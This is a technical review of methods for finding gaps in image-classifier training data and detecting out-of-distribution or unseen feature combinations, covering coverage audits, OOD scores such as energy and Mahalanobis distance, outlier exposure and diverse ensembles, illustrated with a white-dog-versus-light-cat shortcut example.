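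Missing combinations alone are also a doubtful guide to which samples to label next. When Cody and colleagues retrained their upright-digit network only on uncovered images from a new angle, its accuracy did not improve. In *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage*, Katragadda, Cody and colleagues (2023) scored each unlabelled sample by its missing combinations of up to six factors, giving less weight to larger combinations. Across six datasets, choosing the highest-scoring samples did worse than choosing at random for two of the three model types. Multiplying the score by the current model's uncertainty worked much better. When samples chosen this way for one model type were reused to train the other two, they gave the best median results of the seven methods tested.

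### Minimum counts and maximal uncovered patterns

Combinatorial coverage counts a combination of features, such as a white dog, as covered if it appears in the data once. In *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset*, Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish (2018) instead require a minimum number of examples. They suggest a threshold of around 30, based on a rule of thumb from survey research that even a minor subgroup needs 20 to 50 samples.

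Their patterns fix the values of some attributes and leave the others open, as in "light dog, anywhere". A pattern is uncovered if the number of rows that match it is below the threshold. Their definition doesn't include the class label among the attributes, so an auditor of the pet data has to add species as one, because colour alone would show no gap.

Suppose the training set has 500 dark dogs and 500 light cats, half of each indoors and half outdoors. Six patterns are uncovered: light dogs in any location, light dogs indoors, light dogs outdoors, and the same three for dark cats. Listing all six would be redundant, since a dataset without light dogs has none indoors or outdoors. Asudeh and colleagues report only the maximal uncovered patterns, which fall below the threshold but reach it if any one condition is dropped. In this example, they are "light dog" and "dark cat". Dropping "light"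 from the first leaves 500 dogs, and dropping "dog" leaves 500 light animals.

The simplest way to find these patterns is to count the training examples that match each possible pattern. An attribute with c values has c + 1 options in a pattern, because it can also be left open, so 15 yes-or-no attributes give 3¹⁵ patterns, or about 14 million. Some of this counting can be skipped, because adding a condition to a pattern never increases its count. Every more specific version of an uncovered pattern is therefore also uncovered, and every more general version of a covered pattern is also covered.

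Their fastest algorithm, DeepDiver, uses both halves of this rule. It starts with no conditions and adds them one at a time until the count falls below the threshold. In the pet data it might go from "indoors" (500 pictures) to "light, indoors" (250) to "light dog, indoors" (none). It then removes conditions as long as the pattern stays uncovered. Removing "indoors" leaves "light dog", which still has no pictures. "Light" and "dog" each have 500, so "light dog" is maximal. The algorithm can then skip everything more general or more specific than "light dog" as it looks for the next gap.

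No algorithm can be fast on every dataset, because the number of maximal uncovered patterns can grow exponentially with the number of attributes. Still, the method processed a million Airbnb listings with up to 17 attributes in under two minutes. With 35 attributes, it took about ten seconds to find the gaps involving one or two attributes, which usually matter most.

Asudeh and colleagues also audited a dataset of 6,889 criminal defendants, which the news organisation ProPublica had published in an investigation of software that predicts reoffending. They examined sex, age, race and marital status with a threshold of 10. Each value met the threshold on its own, but the audit found 65 maximal uncovered patterns, 19 of which involved just two attributes. One of those 19 was widowed Hispanics. The dataset contained two, both repeat offenders.

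To measure how a gap affects accuracy, they trained a decision tree without any of the dataset's 100 Hispanic women. It was 76% accurate overall but less than 50% accurate on 20 of those women held back for testing. Accuracy on the 20 improved as they added the other 80 to the training data, with smaller gains after about 40, while overall accuracy stayed at 76%. With only 20 test cases, each person changes the result by five percentage points, so the point at which the gains shrink is uncertain. Leaving out other groups gave 39% accuracy for women of "other" races and 59% for men, so the effect of leaving out a group entirely can vary considerably between groups.

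### The least data that would fill the gaps

One new picture can count toward several missing pairs. If all the dogs in the training set are dark and outdoors, and all the cats are light and indoors, six of the 12 pairs are missing: light dogs, dark cats, dogs indoors, cats outdoors, dark animals indoors and light animals outdoors. Pictures of light dogs indoors cover two of these pairs, dark cats indoors two more, and light cats outdoors the last two. With a threshold of 30 pictures per pair, 90 new pictures are enough, rather than the 180 needed if each counted toward only one missing pair.

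Choosing the smallest set of combinations that matches every missing pattern is the hitting set problem. It is NP-hard, so researchers don't expect to find an algorithm that solves every large case quickly. Asudeh and colleagues use a greedy method that repeatedly picks the combination matching the most remaining patterns. This method does not always find the smallest set. In the example, it could pick light dogs indoors and then dark cats outdoors. The last two gaps would then each need their own combination, for a total of four. But the number of combinations it picks is guaranteed to be at most a logarithmic factor times the minimum.

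People still have to decide which gaps matter. The method lets an expert rule out impossible combinations, such as pregnant men, and ignore gaps that would never come up in use. The minimum can also miss gaps at a finer level of detail than the one chosen. The 90 pictures above cover every pair of features but include no light dogs outdoors. Chen and colleagues repaired the dog and cat example by adding pictures and retraining the model.

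### How often each combination occurs

A classifier can do poorly on a group even when that group meets a minimum count. In Waterbirds, all four combinations of bird and background pass a threshold of 30 training pictures, and even the rarest, waterbirds on land, has 56. The 1,387 blond men in CelebA also pass. Yet worst-group accuracy was poor on both datasets. The groups' relative sizes affected what the classifiers learned, and counting each group separately doesn't take this into account.

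DataEval's *Dataset Bias and Coverage*, part of the documentation for a set of data-checking tools, treats balance and coverage as separate properties. Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025), in a pilot study by NIST and Virginia Tech, combined the two by measuring how often each combination of feature values occurs. A model learns from repetition, and they argue that a single example of a combination may not influence it at all. Ordinary software, by contrast, usually fails every time it is given a faulty combination, so one test is enough to find the fault.

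One study examined how skew, an imbalance in how often feature combinations appear in the training data, affected the performance of several classical machine learning algorithms trained on one open dataset. Skew sometimes reduced performance and sometimes improved it. Feature importance methods, which estimate how much a model depends on each feature, did not predict which skews would affect performance. Adding data did not necessarily undo the effect.

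The last finding fits the account of shortcuts given earlier. Collecting ten times as many Waterbirds pictures in the same way would give 560 waterbirds on land, well above any threshold in this section, but they would still be 1.2% of the data. Whether more data helps depends on which combinations it contains. One dataset is not enough to show how common these effects are, and the improvements from skew are a reason not to balance every combination automatically. An audit should at least report the proportions next to the counts.

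### Continuous features and embeddings

Continuous attributes such as age and brightness have no natural categories. An auditor can divide them into bins, but the edges are arbitrary, and a cut after 35 puts people aged 35 and 36 in different groups. In *Identifying Insufficient Data Coverage for Ordinal Continuous-Valued Attributes*, Asudeh, Shahbazi and colleagues (2021) count neighbours instead. They rescale every attribute to run from 0 to 1 and call a point covered if at least k training points lie within a radius ρ of it. They again suggest a k of about 30.

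The radius is harder to choose. They suggest making the neighbourhood large enough to hold c × k points if the n training points were spread evenly, with c around 2. With two attributes, a neighbourhood is a circle of area πρ², so ρ = √(ck/(πn)), which gives 0.044 for 10,000 points and k = 30. Alternatively, they suggest adjusting the radius until a fixed share of the space, such as 10%, is uncovered. This always produces a list of the emptiest regions, whether or not they are empty enough to cause trouble.

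One method computes the uncovered region exactly when there are two attributes. With more attributes this becomes too slow, so the method draws random points, checks whether each is covered, and trains a classifier to distinguish covered from uncovered points. A decision tree fitted to the same points then describes the uncovered region as readable ranges of values.

A picture of a cat illustrates the danger of gaps in the training data. The task is to predict from two coordinates whether a point lies on the cat or the background. After all training points were removed from a patch that included an ear, a decision tree drew a straight edge across the gap and cut off the ear. In the patch, it labelled 54% of the cat's points as background, compared with less than 5% overall. If the patch had been in the middle of the cat's body, the tree would probably have filled it in correctly. A gap can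 therefore lead to errors, depending on what lies inside it.

As with the patterns, the definition ignores class labels, so it can count the white dog as covered even when all its neighbours are cats. In the two-feature classifier of the previous section, dogs were at (3, 1), cats at (−3, −1) and the white dog at (−3, 1). Suppose there are thousands of training pictures close to each of the first two points. With a radius of 1, the white dog has no neighbours and is uncovered. With a radius of 2.5, it is covered by thousands of neighbours, all of them cats. Counting only neighbours of the same class would leave it uncovered at this radius too, since the nearest dogs are about 6 units away, but the test pictures would then need labels.

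Pictures usually have to be compared by their embeddings, which have hundreds of dimensions, and the rule for the radius doesn't work in that many dimensions. For 10,000 points spread evenly over 512 dimensions, it gives a radius of about 5.5, while two random points are typically about 9.2 apart, so nearly everything would count as uncovered. Real embeddings form clusters, so it makes more sense to take the radius from the data, for example as the distance within which 95% of training pictures have k neighbours.

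The result also depends on which network supplies the embeddings. A classifier that has learned the colour shortcut may place white dogs among the light cats, and an audit based on its embeddings would then miss the gap. It is safer to use embeddings from a network trained on other data, preferably data in which colour and species vary independently.

### Attributes nobody listed

All the counting methods work only for attributes in the table. If Chen and colleagues' table had included coat colour, a count would have revealed the problem in seconds instead of weeks. But pet photographs normally come with only a species label, and someone has to suspect that colour matters before paying people to record it. Software such as the Coverage of Data Explorer, which NIST's *Combinatorial Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* uses in its practical exercises, makes the counting easy, but the attributes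 still have to be recorded first.

One way to get attributes without human labels is to use autoencoder regions, as Cody and colleagues did. They found some correlation only when they used these regions. But the regions have no names, so someone who reads that "digit 7 in region 14" is missing won't know what to photograph.

A vision-language model can supply named attributes by answering questions such as "What colour is the animal?" for every training picture. Its mistakes matter more here than the average error rate suggests, because they can fill a cell that should be empty. Suppose the training set has 10,000 dark dogs and no light ones, and the model wrongly describes 0.5% of the dogs as light. The table will show 50 light dogs, which passes a threshold of 30. Mistakes can also empty a cell that should be filled, for example if the model describes the only light dog as a cat. The benchmark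 with black bananas and purple lions suggests that models are more likely to make such mistakes on unusual combinations.

Rare cells are small enough to check by hand. A person can look through 50 pictures labelled as light-coloured dogs in a few minutes, and should do so before accepting that the combination is covered. An apparently empty cell takes more work, because any light-coloured dogs the model has mislabelled are somewhere among the thousands of other pictures. Searching the embeddings for the nearest neighbours of a known light-coloured dog is a reasonable place to start.

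## Scoring a single test sample with one model

An OOD score rates one test image at a time, using the outputs or embeddings of an existing classifier. Unlike an audit of the training data, it doesn't require the relevant attribute to have been recorded. Researchers have proposed dozens of these scores, but most are variations on four.

### Four scores and what they measure

The first is one minus the softmax confidence. If p(c) is the probability that the classifier assigns to class c, then

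OOD score = 1 − max p(c)

This measures the classifier's doubt about which of its labels is right.

Energy uses the logits directly. If z(c) is the logit of class c, then

OOD score = −ln Σ exp(z(c))

where the sum runs over all classes. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so logits of 3 and 0 give the same 95% confidence as logits of 10 and 7. Their energies are −3.05 and −10.05, so the second picture counts as much more familiar. Energy therefore measures how strong the evidence for the known labels is overall, as well as how clearly one label wins.

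Mahalanobis distance ignores the logits and works on the embedding, h. If μ(c) is the average embedding of the training pictures in class c, then

OOD score = min (h − μ(c))ᵀ S⁻¹ (h − μ(c))

where the minimum is over the classes, and the matrix S describes how much embeddings vary within a class in each direction. With a single feature, this is the squared number of standard deviations between the picture and the nearest class average. The formula treats each class as a bell-shaped cloud (a normal distribution).

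Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, tested that assumption on real embeddings and rejected it. They proposed a score that makes no assumption about the shape of the cloud. It rescales every embedding to length 1, sorts the training embeddings by their distance from the test picture, and takes the distance to the k-th nearest:

OOD score = ‖u − u(k)‖, with u = h / ‖h‖

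The score uses the k-th neighbour instead of the first so that one odd training picture cannot make a test picture look covered. It is closely related to the neighbour counts that Asudeh and colleagues used for auditing, because a picture's k-th neighbour lies within a radius ρ exactly when at least k training points do.

Sun and colleagues used k = 50 for CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training pictures, and k = 200 for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten. On CIFAR-10, the average FPR95 over five OOD datasets was 57.7% for softmax confidence, 38.0% for energy, 37.9% for Mahalanobis distance and 30.8% for the neighbour distance. The rates varied widely between datasets. Mahalanobis distance wrongly accepted 9% of photographed house numbers but 84% of the pictures in a collection of scenes, while the rate for the neighbour distance ranged from 25% to 51%.

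The embedding mattered more than the choice between the two distances. Training the network with a contrastive method, which pulls pictures with the same label together, lowered the neighbour distance's FPR95 to 11.1%. This works well for separating CIFAR-10 from house numbers, but it doesn't protect against a shortcut, because a network can use colour just as well as shape to pull all the dogs together.

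### The white dog in the two-feature example

With its weights scaled up to (1.5, 0.5), the two-feature classifier outputs −4 for the white dog at (−3, 1) and labels it a cat with 98.2% confidence. The confidence-based OOD score is therefore 0.018, compared with 0.007 for a dark dog at (3, 1).

The white dog ranks as less familiar, as it should, but a brown dog with a colour value of 2 instead of 3 ranks as even less familiar. Its output is 1.5 × 2 + 0.5 = 3.5, so its confidence is 97.1% and its OOD score is 0.029. A detector would therefore flag this correctly classified brown dog before the misclassified white dog. If more than 5% of ID pictures are like this brown dog, a threshold that accepts 95% of ID pictures will let the white dog through.

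Energy does no better than confidence. If the two logits are equal in size and opposite in sign, both scores depend only on the size of the output, so they rank all pictures in the same order. No other function of the logits would help either, because a greyish cat with a colour value of −2.33 has an output of 1.5 × (−2.33) − 0.5 = −4, the same as the white dog's.

A neighbour distance can do better because it uses the features before the classifier adds them up. The nearest training pictures to the white dog are the light cats, which differ from it by 2 units of shape. A real embedding also has hundreds of other features, in which pictures differ for all sorts of reasons. Suppose these put an ordinary picture about 1 unit from its k-th nearest neighbour, and 95% of ordinary pictures within 1.2 units. Squared distances add up, so the white dog is √(1² + 2²) = 2.24 units from its k-th neighbour,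 and the detector flags it. (This leaves out the rescaling to length 1, which changes the numbers but not the argument.)

The result depends on which features survive in the embedding:

| Features in the embedding | Distance for the white dog | Flagged at 1.2? | Predicted label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and shape | 2.24 | yes | cat |
| Colour, with shape at a tenth of its strength | 1.02 | no | cat |
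| Colour only | 1.00 | no | cat |
| Shape only | 1.00 | no | dog |

So the distance helps only if the embedding kept shape strongly enough for it to stand out from everything else. The embedding must also have kept colour, although the miss in the last row is harmless because a classifier that uses only shape labels the white dog correctly.

Mahalanobis distance partly avoids the problem in the second row because it measures each direction relative to its own spread. If shape shrinks to a tenth, its spread within each class also shrinks to a tenth, so the white dog stays the same number of standard deviations from the cats. Rescaling cannot recover shape if it is missing altogether.

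### Spurious OOD samples on Waterbirds

Ming and colleagues measured how a shortcut affects detection on real images. They trained networks on versions of Waterbirds in which 50%, 70% or 90% of the birds were on their usual background. Then they used energy to try to distinguish test pictures of birds from land and water scenes without birds. FPR95 on these spurious OOD samples rose from 59.89% at a correlation of 0.5 to 74.22% at 0.7 and 74.39% at 0.9.

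The correlation explains less of this than the trend suggests. At 0.5, each kind of bird is equally common on both backgrounds, so the background carries no information about the class, but the detector still accepted six in ten of the empty scenes. Perhaps an empty lake is hard to flag because it shares most of its pixels with a picture of a duck on one. The increase of 14.5 points is also only slightly larger than the standard deviation between training runs (12 to 13 points). The increase was larger on ordinary OOD samples (house numbers and scenes from other datasets), where average FPR95 went from 19.2% to 37.4% and then 51.3%. A shortcut can therefore weaken detection even for pictures that do not contain the confounded feature.

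Ming and colleagues also compared five scores at a correlation of 0.7. Two later studies ran similar comparisons on Waterbirds. Regmi (2024), in *Going Beyond Conventional OOD Detection*, also trained the network on the birds, but took the ordinary OOD samples from more varied natural photographs. Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, used embeddings from a pretrained network without training it further. The table gives FPR95 in per cent. The Gram score compares correlations between features inside the network with those typical of the training data.

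| Score | Ordinary, Ming | Ordinary, Regmi | Spurious, Ming | Spurious, Regmi | Spurious, Zohrabi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 47.5 | 50.9 | 74.7 | 60.4 | 87.9 |
| Energy | 37.4 | 50.5 | 74.2 | 59.2 | 89.2 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.80 | 48.4 | 69.35 | 93.6 | 49.2 |
| Gram score | 0.65 | 97.2 | 58.3 | 92.7 | – |
| Neighbour distance | – | – | – | – | 4.8 |

Ming and colleagues found that Mahalanobis distance was almost perfect on ordinary OOD samples and poor on spurious ones. They concluded that feature-based scores have an advantage, at least for ordinary samples. The other columns make this hard to generalise. With Regmi's photographs, Mahalanobis distance accepted almost half of the ordinary OOD samples and did much worse than softmax confidence on the spurious ones. House numbers may just be very easy to distinguish from birds. Softmax confidence and energy give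 similar results in every spurious column, as the two-feature example would suggest for a classifier with two classes.

All the spurious samples in these studies come from unseen classes, not unseen combinations. The pictures contain no bird, so neither label is right. A waterbird on land, the counterpart of the white dog, counts as ID in these tests, so flagging it would worsen a detector's result. A low FPR95 in these tests is therefore no evidence that a detector using the score would flag a white dog.

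### The argument that these scores answer the wrong question

Li and colleagues argue that such failures are unavoidable for any score based on a classifier trained only on ID data. They object to confidence because doubt about the label is not the same as unfamiliarity. A similar objection applies to distances, which only measure whether the embedding is unusual. Pictures from a different distribution often have unusual embeddings, but they are not guaranteed to.

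Their simplest demonstration uses a network trained on photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks, which it classified with 95% accuracy. On photographs of dogs, Mahalanobis distance detected the unfamiliar class with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. The embeddings of the dogs overlapped almost entirely with those of the cats. A network can distinguish cats from airplanes and trucks by their fur, and nothing in its training requires it to learn how cats differ from dogs.

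Li and colleagues tested how much of the problem a better score could solve. They took embeddings from four networks trained on ImageNet and trained a linear classifier on both ID and OOD images. This classifier, which they call an oracle, had information that no real detector would have, but it still could not cleanly separate new images on the harder OOD datasets. They treat the gap between its AUROC and 1 as irreducible error, because no score can use information that the embedding lacks.

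"Irreducible" is a little too strong. A linear classifier can only draw a flat boundary, so it may miss OOD samples that lie between two groups of ID samples, which a neighbour distance might detect. In a plot by Ming and colleagues, pictures of bald men lay between the two classes of a network trained to recognise grey hair, although some overlapped with the classes. Still, the oracle is a reasonable estimate of what the embedding contains, and real scores did considerably worse.

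Much of that shortfall came from irrelevant directions in the embedding. When Li and colleagues used the OOD images to choose which directions to keep, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that worked best for one OOD dataset made detection worse on others, so nobody could choose them without knowing what kind of OOD data to expect.

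The white dog shows how irrelevant directions can hide a relevant one. Suppose it lies 8 standard deviations from the cats in shape, which adds 64 to its squared Mahalanobis distance. Each other direction adds about 1 for any picture. With 500 directions, 95% of ordinary pictures have a total below about 553, and the white dog's total of about 564 is slightly above that limit. With 2,000 directions, the limit is about 2,105 and the white dog's total is about 2,064, so the detector accepts it.

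Confidence-based scores fail in two other ways. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects that have their own labels, so a classifier is rightly unsure which to choose. When human annotators had given the ID photographs more than one label, these scores separated them from OOD pictures with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Networks were also so confident about pictures of striped textures, which match none of the ImageNet classes, that the scores detected them about as well as chance.

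Even a perfect model of the training data would not be enough for the best possible test, which compares how probable a sample is under the OOD distribution with how probable it is under the ID distribution. The training data only provide information about the ID distribution. In an example from Li and colleagues, each sample is a single number. ID samples follow a normal distribution with mean 0, and OOD samples follow one with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Using a perfect model of the ID data to flag improbable samples means flagging numbers far from 0 in either direction, which gives an AUROC of 0.86. Flagging only large numbers gives 0.92, but this requires knowing that OOD numbers tend to be larger.

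This argument convincingly proves that no such score can work everywhere. The scores can still be useful, since the example of airplanes, cats and trucks was chosen to make them fail. How well a score works on a particular kind of gap depends mostly on whether the embedding contains the relevant feature and on how much other information it contains.

A later paper, *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026), supports the distinction between those two conditions. It compared detectors in 19 settings drawn from seven datasets. A linear classifier trained with labelled OOD samples reached an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector without such labels matched it. The information needed to identify OOD samples was usually present, but the detectors without labels failed to isolate it.

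Balachandran also traced one detector's apparent failure to an error in the test. On a standard collection of documents, the detector had an AUROC of 0.326 for memos, which is worse than guessing. The memos were supposed to be OOD, but the training data included memos, so the detector correctly scored them as familiar. After Balachandran removed them from the training data and retrained the model, the AUROC rose to 0.911. The result for dogs can't have the same explanation, because that network's training data contained no dogs.

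### What pretraining improves

If a network has not learned the right features, training it on more varied pictures first helps. Li and colleagues tested softmax confidence on ImageNet-OOD, which contains pictures from outside the usual 1,000 ImageNet classes. FPR95 was 77.4% for ResNet-50, a standard network trained on ImageNet alone, and 56.2% for the largest version of DINOv2, which learned from a large collection of unlabeled internet pictures. The oracle's error for this DINOv2 model was still over 5%, and the best practical score did much worse than the oracle.

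Some of the gains from pretraining come from exposure to the supposedly unfamiliar material. Among 54 models, those pretrained on ImageNet-21K were much better at detecting ImageNet-OOD pictures, which come from that collection, but their ordinary accuracy was almost the same. The benchmark results therefore overstate how well these models would detect truly new classes. Such exposure is still useful for a pet classifier, because a large pretraining collection almost certainly includes white dogs.

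A network's classification accuracy doesn't reliably predict how well it detects out-of-distribution samples. Li and colleagues found that the two improved together among weaker models, but that detection performance varied more once ImageNet accuracy passed about 75%. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compares 56 versions of ResNet-50 that were trained differently. Detection performance, averaged over 21 detectors, improved with accuracy at first and then declined.

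When Zohrabi and colleagues fine-tuned their pretrained networks on Waterbirds, detection of spurious OOD samples generally got worse, especially for feature-based scores. This fits the two-feature example, since training on confounded data can shrink the features that the shortcut does not need. As with audits, it seems safer to take the embeddings from a network trained on other data.

This worked very well on Waterbirds, where the neighbour distance had an FPR95 of 4.8%, but not on CelebA, where the classes were hair colours and the OOD samples were bald men. There the same method had an FPR95 of 94.4%, and none of the 12 scores in the comparison did better than 93.7%. A general-purpose embedding may represent a man's face in much the same way whether or not he has hair.

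SPROD, the method Zohrabi and colleagues proposed, was the best of the 12. It computes the average embedding of each class and uses these averages to classify the training pictures. The pictures it misclassifies are likely to be exceptions to the shortcut, such as waterbirds on land, so it gives them their own averages. It then reassigns each picture to the nearest average within its class, recomputes the averages, and scores a test picture by its distance to the nearest one. SPROD's mean FPR95 over five datasets was 49.1%, compared with 58.4% for the neighbour distance.

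SPROD needs some exceptions in the training data. For example, it can learn to treat white dogs as familiar dogs if the data contain a few of them to average as a group, but not if the data contain none.

### Training on outliers

A more direct way to improve a score is to train the classifier on examples of what it should reject. Outlier exposure adds a second set of pictures to the training data and penalises the network for confident predictions on them. It minimises

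error on ID pictures + α × error on outliers

where the "correct" answer for an outlier is an equal probability for every class, and α sets the importance of the second part.

Li and colleagues tried this with a network trained on CIFAR-10. It improved the detection of most unseen classes, but not of handwritten digits, which look very different from the outliers. It also reduced ordinary accuracy, and on blurred, noisy or otherwise shifted pictures of the known classes, accuracy fell by more than 10%. That is a serious drawback for anyone who wants a white dog labelled "dog". A network trained to give low confidence on unfamiliar pictures will also give low confidence on some that it could have classified correctly.

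Adding an explicit class for "anything else" had a similar limitation. One network was trained to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. It correctly rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

Regmi makes outliers from the training pictures. The method, ASCOOD, calculates which pixels contribute most to the logit of the correct class and distorts them strongly. In a picture of a bird on a lake, this ideally destroys the bird and leaves the lake. The network then learns to classify the original picture and to give every class equal probability for the distorted one. On Waterbirds, FPR95 for spurious OOD samples fell from 60.4% to 11.4%, while accuracy was 93.6%, compared with 93.7% for ordinary training. On CelebA, FPR95 fell less, from 56.0% to 42.6%.

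These are excellent results for empty scenes. They may not carry over to the dogs and cats, because ASCOOD finds the important pixels using the same network it is training. If that network has learned the colour rule, those pixels will be the ones showing the coat, and the method could distort the colour and preserve the shape. The accuracy figures also come from ordinary test pictures, whereas the large losses from outlier exposure occurred on shifted ones.

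### Checking objects and parts

Most scores use one embedding or one set of logits for the whole image. Two methods from 2026 instead assess what the image contains and whether its contents belong together.

Dai, Chen and Yu (2026), in *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis*, divide each picture into six overlapping regions of attention, called slots, and classify each slot separately. They record which combinations of predicted classes occur in the training pictures, then check whether a test picture's combination is among them. For instance, a picture with slots labelled "dog", "dog" and "cat" might be familiar, while one with "penguin" and "camel" together would not be. The confidence formula depends on whether the slots all agree, form a known combination or form a new one.

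This method resembles an audit of feature combinations, except that the labels come from the network. Colour is not one of the labels, so the method cannot record "white dog" as missing. It could still detect a white dog indirectly if the slots on the coat gave "cat" and those on the muzzle gave "dog". That mixture would be new, because dark dogs and light cats would each produce consistent labels. This would again require the network to have learned something about shape.

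The gains are modest on difficult pictures. On SSB-hard, a set of 49,000 pictures from classes that closely resemble those in ImageNet, FPR95 was 76.8% with one pretrained network, 78.4% with DINOv2, and between 79.3% and 90.0% with the nine other methods tested. Even the best method therefore accepted more than three quarters of the unfamiliar pictures.

Liu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, break each object into parts. A language model lists the parts of each class, such as the body and handle of a basket. CLIP, the vision-language model, then helps locate these parts in the picture, and the method blurs everything else. One score measures how well each part matches its description. A second score compares the layout of the parts with that in training pictures. To compute it, the method matches points on the parts, finds the shift, rotation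 or stretch that best aligns them, and penalises any remaining mismatch. The final score is a weighted sum of the two.

The method's FPR95 was 46.4% on generated pictures of objects with a part in an impossible position, such as a cup with its handle on the inside. The best existing method had an FPR95 of 55.4%, and CLIP's version of softmax confidence had 95.5%. On real ImageNet classes that share similar parts in different arrangements, the method's FPR95 was 66.7%, compared with 74.9% for the best existing method. The full method is slower, processing 1.5 pictures per second compared with 89 for the CLIP confidence score.

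Liu and colleagues use "compositional" to describe familiar parts in the wrong arrangement, not an "unseen combination". Such an arrangement usually indicates that the object is not what it seems. A white dog has a dog's ears, muzzle and legs in the usual places, so the layout score should treat it as an ordinary dog. If CLIP also recognises it as a dog, there is no reason to flag it, but a separate classifier that had learned the colour rule would still label it a cat.

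## Building an ensemble that notices unseen combinations

A classifier that has learned the colour rule gives no sign of error when it labels a white dog "cat". But a second classifier that relied on shape would label the same picture "dog", and the disagreement would be a useful warning. An ensemble reveals such disagreements by running several models on the same picture, so that a detector can average or compare their predictions. This works only if the models have learned different rules, and ordinary training does little to ensure that.

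### Entropy and disagreement

The standard version is the deep ensemble. It consists of several copies of one network, often five, trained on the same data from different random starting weights and with the examples in a different order. To score a picture, the detector averages the members' softmax probabilities and computes the entropy of the result:

H(p) = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

where p(c) is the averaged probability of class c and the sum runs over all classes. Entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. With two classes, the maximum is ln 2, or 0.69 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms).

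This number has two parts:

entropy of the average = average entropy of the members + disagreement

The first part is high when the individual members are unsure. The second part, also called mutual information, is zero when all members give the same probabilities and highest when each is certain of a different class. The table shows three invented cases, each with three members.

| Picture | Each member's probability of "cat" | Average | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Disagreement |
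|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White dog, members use the same features | 0.98, 0.98, 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| White dog, members use different features | 0.98, 0.30, 0.05 | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Half-hidden cat | 0.55, 0.55, 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |

In the first case the ensemble is as confidently wrong as a single model, and adding a hundred more members of the same kind would not change that. In the second case the members disagree, so the average is close to even and the entropy is nearly at its maximum. The averaged prediction is correct, but only barely, with 0.56 for "dog". The half-hidden cat has the same entropy as the second white dog, but all of it comes from members that are individually uncertain. Only the split between individual uncertainty and disagreement distinguishes this boundary sample from the coverage gap.

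The two-feature classifier shows why a deep ensemble tends to produce the first case. Gradient descent leads every member to weights near (1.5, 0.5), so they all give the white dog about a 98.2% probability of being a cat. The entropy is 0.09, still lower than the 0.13 for the correctly classified brown dog. The ensemble could instead contain one classifier that uses only colour, one that uses only shape and one that uses both, all equally confident on the training pictures. Their probabilities of "cat" for the white dog are 99.3%, 0.7% and 98.2%, with an entropy of 0.64. All three label the brown dog correctly, with an entropy of 0.11, so the detector now correctly ranks the white dog as more uncertain.

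### Thirty classifiers on ten sets of features

Chen and colleagues built their detector on this principle. They started from deep ensembles, which they regarded as the best method available, and argued that copies of one network cover too few features and too few ways of using them. Their detector works in four steps:

1. It describes each picture by ten sets of features. Six come from neural networks: three VGG networks with random starting weights, an Inception-v3, a MobileNet and a ResNet. The other four are older, hand-made descriptions. Three of these (SIFT, BRIEF and ORB) record patterns of light and dark around distinctive points, and the fourth uses superpixels, which are groups of neighbouring pixels that look alike.
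2. It trains three classifiers on each set of features, which makes 30. All are logistic regressions, a simple linear classifier, but they differ in how strongly training penalises large weights. This is the regularisation strength, and its three settings are 10⁻⁵, 1 and 10⁵.
3. It averages the 30 sets of class probabilities for each test picture.
4. It uses the entropy of the average as the OOD score.

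The detector only ranks the pictures. A separate grid display, which places similar pictures side by side, helps users find out why a picture scored high.

Two of the three tests used unseen combinations, which is rare in this literature. In the first, Chen and colleagues trained on 2,603 pictures of dark dogs and light cats, then tested on 637 pictures of the same kind and 640 of light dogs and dark cats. The second used 5,768 training photographs of house numbers, each showing a dark 3 on a light background or a light 5 on a dark one. Its test set had 2,668 such images and 2,578 with the colours reversed. The third was a conventional test with unseen classes. The ensemble trained on all 60,000 digits in the MNIST training set and had to distinguish 10,000 other digits from 18,726 images in notMNIST, a collection of letters.

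The table gives the AUROC of a deep ensemble of five networks, the full detector, and a smaller version of the detector with one regularisation strength. Chen and colleagues describe the smaller version as using a single logistic regression model, but it has ten classifiers because it applies that model to each of the ten feature sets.

| Test | Deep ensemble | Ten classifiers | 30 classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
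| Light dogs and dark cats | 0.652 | 0.808 | 0.811 |
| Colour-reversed digits | 0.498 | 0.877 | 0.906 |
| Letters | 0.991 | 0.995 | 0.997 |

The deep ensemble was almost perfect on letters but no better than chance on reversed digits, so a good result on unseen classes is no reason to expect a method to detect unseen combinations. The full detector also did better at the top of the ranking, where a person would start looking. Of the 100 dog and cat pictures it scored highest, 93 were OOD, compared with 68 for the deep ensemble. For the house numbers, the figures were 95 and 58. About half the pictures in each test set were OOD, so a random 100 would have contained about 50.

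Ten of the 30 classifiers produced most of the improvement. On dogs and cats, they raised the AUROC by 0.156 over the deep ensemble, and the other 20 added only 0.003. On reversed digits, the gains were 0.379 and 0.029. Varying the features therefore improved detection far more than varying the regularisation. Chen and colleagues tried between one and eleven regularisation strengths and settled on three, because performance was acceptable with three or more. They also warn that adding models with unsuitable settings often made detection worse, because many of those models had low confidence. For example, a classifier whose weights are all close to zero gives every picture a probability near 50%, which raises the entropy of both familiar and unfamiliar pictures.

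"Varying the features" covers several changes, though. The ten-classifier version had twice as many members as the deep ensemble, used several network designs instead of one, and added the hand-made features. Chen and colleagues report no version with only the learned or only the hand-made sets, so it is unclear which sets mattered. The hand-made sets are a plausible source of useful contradictions, because three of them depend on differences in brightness within a small patch and not on the overall colour of the coat. Collaborators who tried the system said that training the detector takes a while, and one of them said that extracting these features was the slowest part.

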